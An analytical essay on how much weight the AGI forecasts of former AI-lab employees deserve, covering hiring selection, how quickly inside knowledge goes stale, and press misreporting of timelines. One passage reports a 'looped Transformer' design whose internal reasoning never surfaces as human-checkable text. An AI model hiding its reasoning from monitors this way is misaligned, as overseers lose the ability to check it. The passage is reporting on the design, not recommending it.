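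Quite a few people with current roles at the labs have also voiced alarm. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at over 10%. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports that Paul Christiano warned of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" in the same week that he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board. Over a thousand lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, so it is hard to argue that staff couldn't voice alarm that year. That claim was more plausible in 2024, when every current OpenAI employee who signed *A Right to Warn* did so anonymously.

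The fear is evidently common, but the dates are less definite. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct", although Coxon had spoken of the end of this decade and Hubinger's own estimate extends to 2036. Clark said he wasn't sure and gave no year.

Twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic discuss the risks on camera at frominside.ai, a website run by the nonprofit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits the sample isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and safety teams are overrepresented. The same selection effect therefore applies to people who speak while still working at the labs.

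One of the twelve, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, in the same series, says he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight. Worried people can evidently either stay or leave, which is a reason to doubt that alarm alone makes someone many times more likely to leave.

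Nanda's figure isn't unusual outside the labs either. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, is much further from the norm, putting the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. He says what people do over the next two to 10 years will decide the outcome, a range consistent with almost any of the forecasts by former insiders.

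### Who joins in the first place

Even if former insiders are typical of their labs, lab staff aren't typical of people who understand AI. Someone who thinks AGI is near has a good reason to apply to a company trying to build it, while someone who thinks it is a century away may prefer a university or another industry.

Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 qualified engineers expect AGI within ten years. If 5% of that group and 1% of the others join a lab, the lab gains 50 people who expect AGI within ten years and 90 who don't. About 36% of the new staff therefore hold this view before seeing any unreleased model, compared with 10% of all the engineers.

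Lab staff had short timelines long before the recent progress. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, described a yearly vote at OpenAI on when AGI would arrive. The estimates differed widely, but half the lab thought it would probably come within 15 years, or by about 2035. The wider surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 gave dates around 2060. OpenAI's staff may have known something about their own research that other scientists didn't, but most of the systems that have since shortened forecasts didn't exist in early 2020. A company founded to build AGI probably attracted people who thought it could be done fairly soon.

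A poll at a smaller company gave similar results. Conjecture, an AI safety company that doesn't build frontier models, surveyed its employees in April 2023, and their 18 answers on AGI clustered around 2030 and 2035 (Conjecture, 2023). These employees had no access to a frontier lab's secrets, so people can arrive at such dates without working at one.

Staff also sort themselves between labs. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse (Fortune, 2025). Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. If others moved for the same reason, Anthropic has been hiring people who take powerful AI especially seriously, and the results of its poll partly reflect that.

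Colleagues at a lab influence each other's views. Kokotajlo warned in 2024 that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. He was talking about whether it would be good for the company to win the race to AGI, but the same pressures could affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The 1,334 answers to Anthropic's poll are therefore much weaker evidence than 1,334 independent forecasts would be.

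Kokotajlo is one of the few people whose timeline is on record from before he joined a lab, and his median then was about 2029. A lab would have to ask the same employees for a forecast when they join, every year afterwards and when they leave to separate the views they arrived with from what they learned there. OpenAI's yearly vote came close to this. If the company kept a record of who voted for what, it could check whether the people who later left and spoke publicly had expected AGI sooner than the colleagues who stayed.

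## How long inside knowledge stays current

Former employees can describe a lab only as it was when they left, even if their views were typical of it. Saunders testified seven months after resigning from OpenAI, and Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* a year after his own resignation. How much the delay matters depends on what they knew. A test score from an unreleased model may be outdated within two months, while a plan for a data centre can stay accurate for years. Knowledge of a lab's research directions and its staff's beliefs usually falls in between.

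*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on Redwood Research's blog, estimates the combined value of all this knowledge. Buck, who works outside the labs, guesses that the private information he would get from a job at a frontier lab would be as useful as a 2.5-month head start on what he would otherwise learn. The median view of the lab employees he has asked is similar. He was judging how much the information would help him make AI go well, which isn't quite the same as how much it would help him date AGI. He also hears more from lab staff than most outsiders do, so an ordinary reader would probably gain more than 2.5 months. But even three times that figure would be shorter than the year between Kokotajlo's resignation and *AI 2027*.

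### Unreleased models

Employees often see what a model can do before the public does. This advantage ends when the company releases the model or publishes its test results. The dates below come from the companies, except the starting date for o1, which comes from Buck and Anders.

| Model | Already inside the company | Made public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (training finished) | March 2023 | 7 months |
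| o1 | November 2023 (early research project) | September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (in internal use) | 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 July 2026 (in training) | 3 September 2026 | At least 6 weeks |

The starting points aren't equivalent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives August 2022 as the end of training, but according to a statement quoted by Willison, the company then spent six months aligning the model, so staff in August were not using the finished product. Q*, the project that led to o1, existed by November 2023, but the system may have been much weaker then. Staff may have seen early versions of Astra well before July.

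The 2026 gaps are still much shorter than the earlier ones. Buck and Anders think competition is the main reason, since a company can no longer hold back a leading model for seven months without losing ground to rivals. Companies have also started to describe some models before releasing them. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so outsiders knew of this possibility nearly four weeks before they could use the model. Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview even though it gave the model to only a few partners.

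Two cases don't establish a trend, and safety concerns as well as competition can affect release dates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. A lab with a more dangerous model might wait much longer.

An early look at a model also changes a forecast little if the model only confirms the existing trend. Suppose the best public model can do tasks that take a person ten hours, and this time horizon doubles every four months. An outsider who trusts the trend expects public models to reach about 15 hours in two and a half months. An employee who tests an unreleased model today that manages 15 hours has learned only that the trend is continuing, which the outsider had already assumed. If it manages 30 hours, progress is one doubling ahead of schedule, and she should bring her AGI date forward by about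 four months, or by more if she concludes that the trend has steepened.

Mythos Preview was a surprise of this kind. Anthropic found that the new model's gains over earlier ones exceeded the previous trend. Employees who noticed this in late February had reason to shorten their timelines six weeks before outsiders got the same information.

### How far the frontier moved after they left

The longest tasks that AI can do become about 3.3 times as long in a year if time horizons double every seven months, and eight times as long if they double every four months. The table applies both rates to the time between leaving OpenAI and speaking in public.

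| Speaker and occasion | Time since leaving | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Saunders, Senate hearing (September 2024) | 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* (April 2025) | 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Kokotajlo, Senate hearing (September 2026) | 29 months | 18 times | About 150 times |

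Former employees can read public results like everyone else, so this growth doesn't make their forecasts wrong by the same factor. It does show how much progress they had to follow from outside. By April 2025, Kokotajlo had seen between one and a half and three doublings as a member of the public.

A former employee's remaining lead is roughly the lead at departure minus the time since. If Saunders had left with a seven-month lead, matching the gap for GPT-4, he would have had none left by the hearing. A ten-month lead, matching the gap for o1, would have lasted three months longer, but OpenAI announced o1 five days before he spoke. Anything he had learned about that model's abilities before February 2024 was therefore of little use to the senators. Even a ten-month lead would have run out about two months before Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*.

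Of the three, only Aschenbrenner published when his information about unreleased models could still have been current. His 2024 essay came out two months after OpenAI fired him and three months before the company announced o1. It is therefore the most likely of these forecasts to have benefited from inside knowledge, although he based its argument on public data. His later forecast of superintelligence in 2028 is less likely to have benefited, because he made it 31 months after leaving.

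### Plans for computing power

Knowledge of a lab's plans for computing power should stay accurate for longer, because a large data centre takes years to finance, build and connect to the grid. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at a Stargate site for Astra, its largest training run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company had announced Stargate in January 2025, 20 months before it released the model. Someone who left OpenAI at the time of the announcement could have made a good guess at how much computing power it would have in 2026.

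Inside knowledge of a lab's planned computing projects stays current the longest, but it is also the hardest to keep secret. A company can't easily hide a project that needs tens of billions of dollars, building permits and a power station's worth of electricity, and outsiders can learn about it from public announcements. Aschenbrenner used public figures for his 2024 estimate of future training compute, which has held up well.

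How a lab divides its computing power is much more private, but it can change within days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on Astra on 7 August. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for most of the fall. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) An employee who left on 6 August knowing these assignments exactly would have been badly out of date a week later.

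### Research directions

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, makes the best case that knowledge of research directions lasts. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he argues that AGI rests on the Transformer (the standard design for language models), large-scale training on text, and reasoning. He thinks the fundamentals that will shape the next decade or more are already in place. If he is right, someone who left OpenAI in 2024 after seeing the early reasoning work already knew the main ingredients, and later models were mostly a matter of execution. OpenAI's description of Astra in *GPT-6 Astra* fits this fairly well, since it credits "years of research and big bets", some of which presumably began before 2024.

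Jerry Tworek, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, originally thought that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI, according to The Decoder. It turned out to be less powerful than he had believed, and he now thinks AGI also needs models that keep learning and can perceive more than text. Buck and Anders think OpenAI's staff learned of the method's limits long before outsiders did.

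Old inside knowledge can therefore be worse than none, because someone who left after the first exciting results but before the disappointing ones might trust what he saw and stay too optimistic for years. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both left around that time, but there is no evidence that this happened to them. Tworek's forecast moved only slightly, and he still expects AGI by 2029. Either the setback was small or his forecast never depended much on that method.

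Labs have also changed how they build models in ways that employees who left earlier could not have seen from inside. Kahn explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (2026) that OpenAI used a "looped Transformer" for part of Astra. An ordinary reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps as text and reads them back. A looped model passes its internal signals through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything, so some of its reasoning never appears as text that people can check.

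Studies cited by Kahn found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a two- to tenfold reduction, or 0.3 to 1 order of magnitude (OOM). At Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 OOM a year, that would equal about seven months to two years of algorithmic progress. The gain for Astra was probably smaller, since OpenAI says it limited the method to keep the model's reasoning readable.

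Steven Adler and Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI well over a year earlier, commented on the design only after the news site The Information had reported it. Adler made his criticism conditional on the report being true, which suggests that he had no independent confirmation. Kokotajlo had already foreseen from outside that the field might go this way. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company adopts a related method in early 2027, based on research that Meta had published. But he apparently had to learn from the press that OpenAI had moved in that direction.

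Rivals also tend to work out a lab's methods. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, one lab jumps ahead, then the others study its models and copy the main advances. Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo all left before the public start of the reasoning era.

Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Buck and Anders take the small gap as a sign that the leading labs have few important technical secrets. They admit that the gap overstates how much outsiders know, because developers of downloadable models probably train them partly on the output of closed ones. A developer can copy a closed model's answers this way without knowing how that model was built.

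### Colleagues and daily work

A former employee's knowledge of his colleagues goes out of date quickly at a fast-growing company. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Gizmodo. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), he writes that the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his first year, by which time he had been there longer than about 70% of the staff. Kokotajlo, who resigned the month before French-Owen arrived, can't have worked there with any of that 70%.

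The beliefs common among a lab's staff may change more slowly than the staff itself. Labs still attract people who think AGI is fairly near, so Toner's account of what OpenAI's employees expected could still have been accurate ten months after she lost her board seat. By the time Saunders testified, however, OpenAI had dissolved his old team, and he told the senators that its leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned. The colleagues whose views he knew best were therefore no longer a guide to what people inside the company thought.

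The work itself has also changed. At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. Someone who left in January would have no first-hand experience of these changes, which bear directly on how soon AI might automate research. OpenAI published the figures in September, so an outsider who read them would then have known more about them than a former employee who left in January and hadn't.

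### Friends at the lab and good judgement

Former insiders can stay better informed than these dates suggest if their friends at the lab keep talking to them. Buck, who doesn't work at a lab, gets a good deal of information this way. His contacts in AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, while other researchers occasionally let slip what sound like important secrets. Such conversations are valuable, but well-connected outsiders have them too. A former safety researcher may also lose contacts inside the lab quickly, since old colleagues may leave too, as many at OpenAI did in 2024. Those who moved to another lab could share information about that one.

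Current employees don't know everything either. Labs keep some projects secret from most of their staff, and employees learn about competitors' work when everyone else does. Buck heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Even on the day they left OpenAI, an employee who relied on that assumption to forecast the whole field's progress would have been too optimistic about its rivals.

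The judgement researchers gain from watching models improve does not go out of date at any obvious point, but researchers with this experience have often been surprised. Buck and Anders note that the response to ChatGPT surprised even those who had worked on it, and that DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected. METR's November 2026 estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was also well above what Kokotajlo's model had predicted.

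Former insiders could make their claims easier to judge by saying how old their information is. French-Owen calls his account "my little window" into a big company, and readers know when he worked there. Saunders also dated his security claims, describing weaknesses that existed "when I was at OpenAI". But he didn't date the reasoning behind his three-year forecast, so the senators couldn't tell whether it rested on what he had seen before February or on what OpenAI had announced the previous week.

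People who have recently left a lab may have more useful knowledge if AI starts to speed up research a great deal. Buck and Anders expect the gap between labs and the public to shrink at first, then perhaps widen sharply if one company gets far enough ahead to use its best models internally without selling them. Someone who had just left such a company could know about progress not visible in public trends. But that knowledge would go out of date faster than Saunders's did, because AI would progress more each month than it did in 2024.

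## How news coverage uses "former OpenAI researcher" as a credential

Two and a half years after Kokotajlo left OpenAI, Voss (2026) still introduced him by his old employer in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. Axios' *First look* (2026) had done the same that July in a report on his team's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The revision in Voss's headline was nine months old and came from a public model, and Kokotajlo had since moved his forecast earlier. A reader could easily mistake the headline for fresh news from someone close to the company.

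### Headlines and the articles under them

Sixteen English-language headlines from 2024 to 2026 show some of what gets lost. Two are about Saunders's testimony, four about Aschenbrenner's essay, two about the launch of *AI 2027* and eight about Kokotajlo's later revisions. The sample is small and far from random. It includes several minor sites and four articles that Kokotajlo's team had publicly said contained errors, so it can show which mistakes happen but not how common they are.

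Six of the 16 headlines name OpenAI. Four call the person a researcher, but none gives any more detail about the job. None includes a numerical probability or a definition of AGI. A headline of a dozen words has little room for these details, so it is fairer to check whether the article includes them.

The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* and the TechTarget report on the same hearing cover Saunders. VCPost's *Former OpenAI Researcher Publishes 165-Page AI Essay, Expects Human-Level AI by 2027* (2024) covers Aschenbrenner. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, also ran the New York Times' launch column on *AI 2027*, under the title *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* covered Kokotajlo's move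 to later dates.

| Article | OpenAI in headline | How likely the date is | What AGI means | Person's job at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Saunders | Yes | "Plausible" | Does most economically valuable work better than people | "Employee" |
| TechTarget, on Saunders | Yes | "Plausible" | Almost human-level cognition | Member of technical staff |
| VCPost, on Aschenbrenner | Yes | He "predicts" it | AI indistinguishable from humans | "Security researcher" |
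| The Star, on *AI 2027* | No | The authors "expect" it | "Human-level machine intelligence", a "fuzzy term" | Governance team |
| The Independent, on the revision | No | 2027 was "most likely" | Not defined | OpenAI not mentioned |
| eWeek, on the revision | No | 2027 was a "central estimate" | Not defined | "Researcher" |

The Decoder's headline quotes the end of Saunders's sentence but leaves out the beginning, where he said he believed it was "plausible". The article itself includes the full quotation. However, neither The Decoder nor TechTarget reported his later answer to Blumenthal, which contained the only number he gave, so their readers couldn't tell how likely he meant by "plausible".

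Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". VCPost reported that he "expects" it, while the Indonesian outlet VOI called it "possible" in *Former OpenAI Researcher Predicts The Possible Realization Of AGI In 2027*. VCPost's verb is defensible, because Aschenbrenner also wrote that "we are on course" for AGI by 2027. Its definition of AGI as a machine indistinguishable from a human is a bigger problem. Aschenbrenner was forecasting AI that could do an AI researcher's job, and a machine could do that while still being distinguishable from a human in other ways.

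Outlets also defined AGI differently when they reported Saunders's forecast. He used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which The Decoder paraphrased fairly well. TechTarget replaced it with AI that gets close to human cognition, which is easier to achieve. The opinion piece in Time began by defining AGI as machines that can learn and do *any* cognitive task a human can, which is harder, and later mentioned that Saunders thought it might be three years away. Although no outlet misquoted him, his three-year estimate therefore referred to three different events.

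News coverage can also present the earliest dates in a set of forecasts as the prediction. Time repeated Blumenthal's "one to three years has been the latest prediction" as a sign that Washington was waking up, and left out the longer estimates that Toner had reported. In October 2026, a headline in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü had Kokotajlo warning that "it" will start in 2028, but the article gives a range of 2028 to 2030 for the start of mass unemployment. The article also includes his probability for superintelligence, about 50% by 2029, which most English-language coverage left out.

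### A scenario's date and its author's forecast

*AI 2027* was especially easy to misreport because its title looks like a forecast. The Week ran an article titled *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* The business magazine Inc. went further in January 2026, with a headline claiming that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". This is wrong even as a summary of the story, because in the darker ending AI becomes superhuman in 2027 but doesn't wipe people out until around 2030.

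Kokotajlo is partly to blame, because he told the New York Times before the launch that his team predicted AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", when his own median was 2028. The columnist quoted him accurately and had no obvious reason to ask whether "we predict" meant a median, a mode or a fictional storyline. Astral Codex Ten subtitled its launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after the launch, the scenario's own page had no note explaining that 2027 was the mode.

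Reporters can keep a forecast's uncertainty without making the story dull. Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo on the New York Times podcast Interesting Times as the "herald of the apocalypse", but said only that the forecast "suggests" some kind of machine god "may" be with us by 2027. He also called Kokotajlo an AI researcher and did not mention OpenAI in the introduction.

### One label for different jobs

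The label "former researcher" fits Kokotajlo, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Jacob Coxon, but they did different work. Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI who wrote internal reports on how the race for AGI might unfold, according to The Star. Saunders was on the technical staff. VCPost and VOI both called Aschenbrenner a "security researcher", perhaps because they confused AI safety with computer security. Kannegieter (2024), in an essay for the legal site Lawfare, correctly named his team as Superalignment. Coxon researched pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

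Coxon, an engineer, would be a better source than Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, on how much the next model is likely to gain from more computing power, at least for a few months after leaving. Kokotajlo would be better on how to combine such facts into a forecast, since that was his job. A reader who sees only the label "former OpenAI researcher" can't make this comparison.

The label also suggests that a forecast rests on inside information. *Former OpenAI researcher shares the next 10 years of AI* (2024), from the Philippine news site Inquirer, uses the label in its headline but also includes Aschenbrenner's one-sentence note about his sources. That note probably helps readers weigh the date he forecasts more than the name of his former employer does.

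### How the press reported Kokotajlo's revisions

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a list of errors in news reports about its new model. It named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and also criticised the Washington Post. It had three complaints:

- Some articles implied that the team had been confident that AGI or another milestone would arrive in 2027.
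- Some compared the old mode with a new median, or with what the model gives when every setting is at its median.
- Some presented the dates on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site was using Lifland's settings.

The second and third mistakes make the revision look much bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but a reader who sees 2027 replaced by 2034 will conclude that he moved his forecast by seven years. The 2034 figure, which the Independent and eWeek correctly reported as a date for superintelligence, appears to have come from the website with Lifland's settings.

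Nine months later, Voss wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The 2027 figure was the scenario's mode. The 2034 figure was for a different event and probably reflected someone else's settings. It was also badly out of date, because by August Kokotajlo's median for AGI was November 2028.

Lifland's team accepts some of the responsibility, conceding that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It later changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. The team also wrote to the publications, but only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

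The Independent made two of the three mistakes on the list without ever mentioning OpenAI, so the company's name can't have caused these errors. Its headline called the speaker an "expert", which is even less informative. The quotation in that headline also came from someone else, Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who told the paper he disagreed with the project's timeline.

News coverage handled the reasons for the revision less well than the dates. FutureSearch quoted Kokotajlo's two reasons for changing his forecast during 2025: "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general." The AI Futures Project explained that the later dates in the new model also came largely from a changed assumption. A good part of the revision therefore corrected the forecasters' own method, and would have been needed even if AI had progressed as they expected.

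The press mostly reported the slower progress. The Independent and eWeek explained the new model by quoting Kokotajlo's remark that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, but he had posted it in November, before the model came out. BTW Media, which called him an "ex-OpenAI researcher", attributed the change to "jagged" progress, meaning that AI is good at some tasks and bad at others that seem no harder. eWeek added another expert's view that institutions and politics slow everything down. Voss cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey dates from March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* came out, so it can't be new evidence that changed Kokotajlo's mind afterwards.

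Two small sites covered the April 2026 move to earlier dates more accurately. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) identified the milestone as the automation of coding, defined it, and gave old and new medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland. gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* gave the team's main reason in its headline, but called the change "a significant shift in expert consensus", which is too broad a conclusion to draw from one small team. Neither headline mentioned OpenAI. Larger outlets may have covered the change too, but readers who had seen only the January headlines would still have thought Kokotajlo's dates were moving later.

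Even a well-informed interviewer can restate a probability as a flat expectation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. He wrote that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance, and Erdil about 20%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. A few lines later he wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, which covers both 2027 and 2028. Someone who put 30% on each year would also be above 50% but would think superintelligence in 2027 unlikely. Patel may still have described Kokotajlo's view correctly, since Kokotajlo had just shortened his timeline again.

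### Whether credentials change what readers believe

In a classic 1951 experiment on how a source's reputation affects readers, the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave 61 students four articles each. The text of each article was the same for everyone, but some students saw the name of a source they were likely to trust and others saw one they were likely to distrust. For example, an article on whether an atomic submarine could be built named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda as its source.

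Hovland and Weiss counted the students who moved towards the article's view and subtracted those who moved away from it. The net change was 23% overall with trusted sources and about 7% with distrusted ones. For the submarine article, it was 36% with trusted sources and zero with distrusted ones. But for an article forecasting whether television would reduce the number of cinemas by 1955, the net change was slightly larger with the distrusted source, at 17% compared with 13%. Only about 60 students answered on each topic, so this small reversal probably means nothing. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that credentials matter as much for forecasts as for other claims.

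When the students answered again four weeks later, the trusted sources no longer had an advantage. If readers of AI news behave the same way, many will remember "AGI by 2027" after they stop connecting it with its source. Leaving out the forecast's probability would then do more harm than giving a vague credential. The comparison is loose, though, because "former OpenAI researcher" and "AI expert" are much more alike than Oppenheimer and Pravda.

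The label "former OpenAI researcher" may also persuade because a former employee seems to be speaking against their own side. In 1966, Elaine Walster and two colleagues found that a convicted criminal could persuade people when he argued for tougher courts, but hardly at all when he argued for more lenient ones. Someone who quits a lab and criticises it resembles the criminal arguing for tougher courts. Forecasting early AGI is different, because the forecast can raise the value of any AI shares the speaker still owns.

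### What a reporter could add

The label is worth keeping because it is short and easy to check, and it tells readers that the speaker has relevant experience and may hold a grudge. Fortune (2026) used Coxon's background well, quoting his own description of his research at both companies and noting that a senior colleague who had stayed at Anthropic agreed with him. The New York Times column reprinted by The Star explained why Kokotajlo had left, mentioned his ties to the effective altruism movement, and quoted a critic who saw no scientific basis for the forecast. It also gave his estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, but not a probability for the date, the only important number missing.

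To make a timeline informative, a reporter needs to add the person's role, when they left, what they stand to gain, what they mean by AGI and how likely they think it is. This takes only a sentence or two. For example, a reporter could have written in August 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024 and now runs a forecasting group funded by donations, thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would match the best human experts at nearly all mental work by November 2028.

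A reader of the AI Futures Project's correction suggested that the team use fixed words for fixed ranges of probability, an approach from intelligence analysis. If "plausible" always meant, say, 10% to 30%, a headline writer could use the word without changing the forecast. When space is short, the forecast's definition of AGI and its probability should take priority over the forecaster's former employer, because without them a reader doesn't know what the person has predicted.
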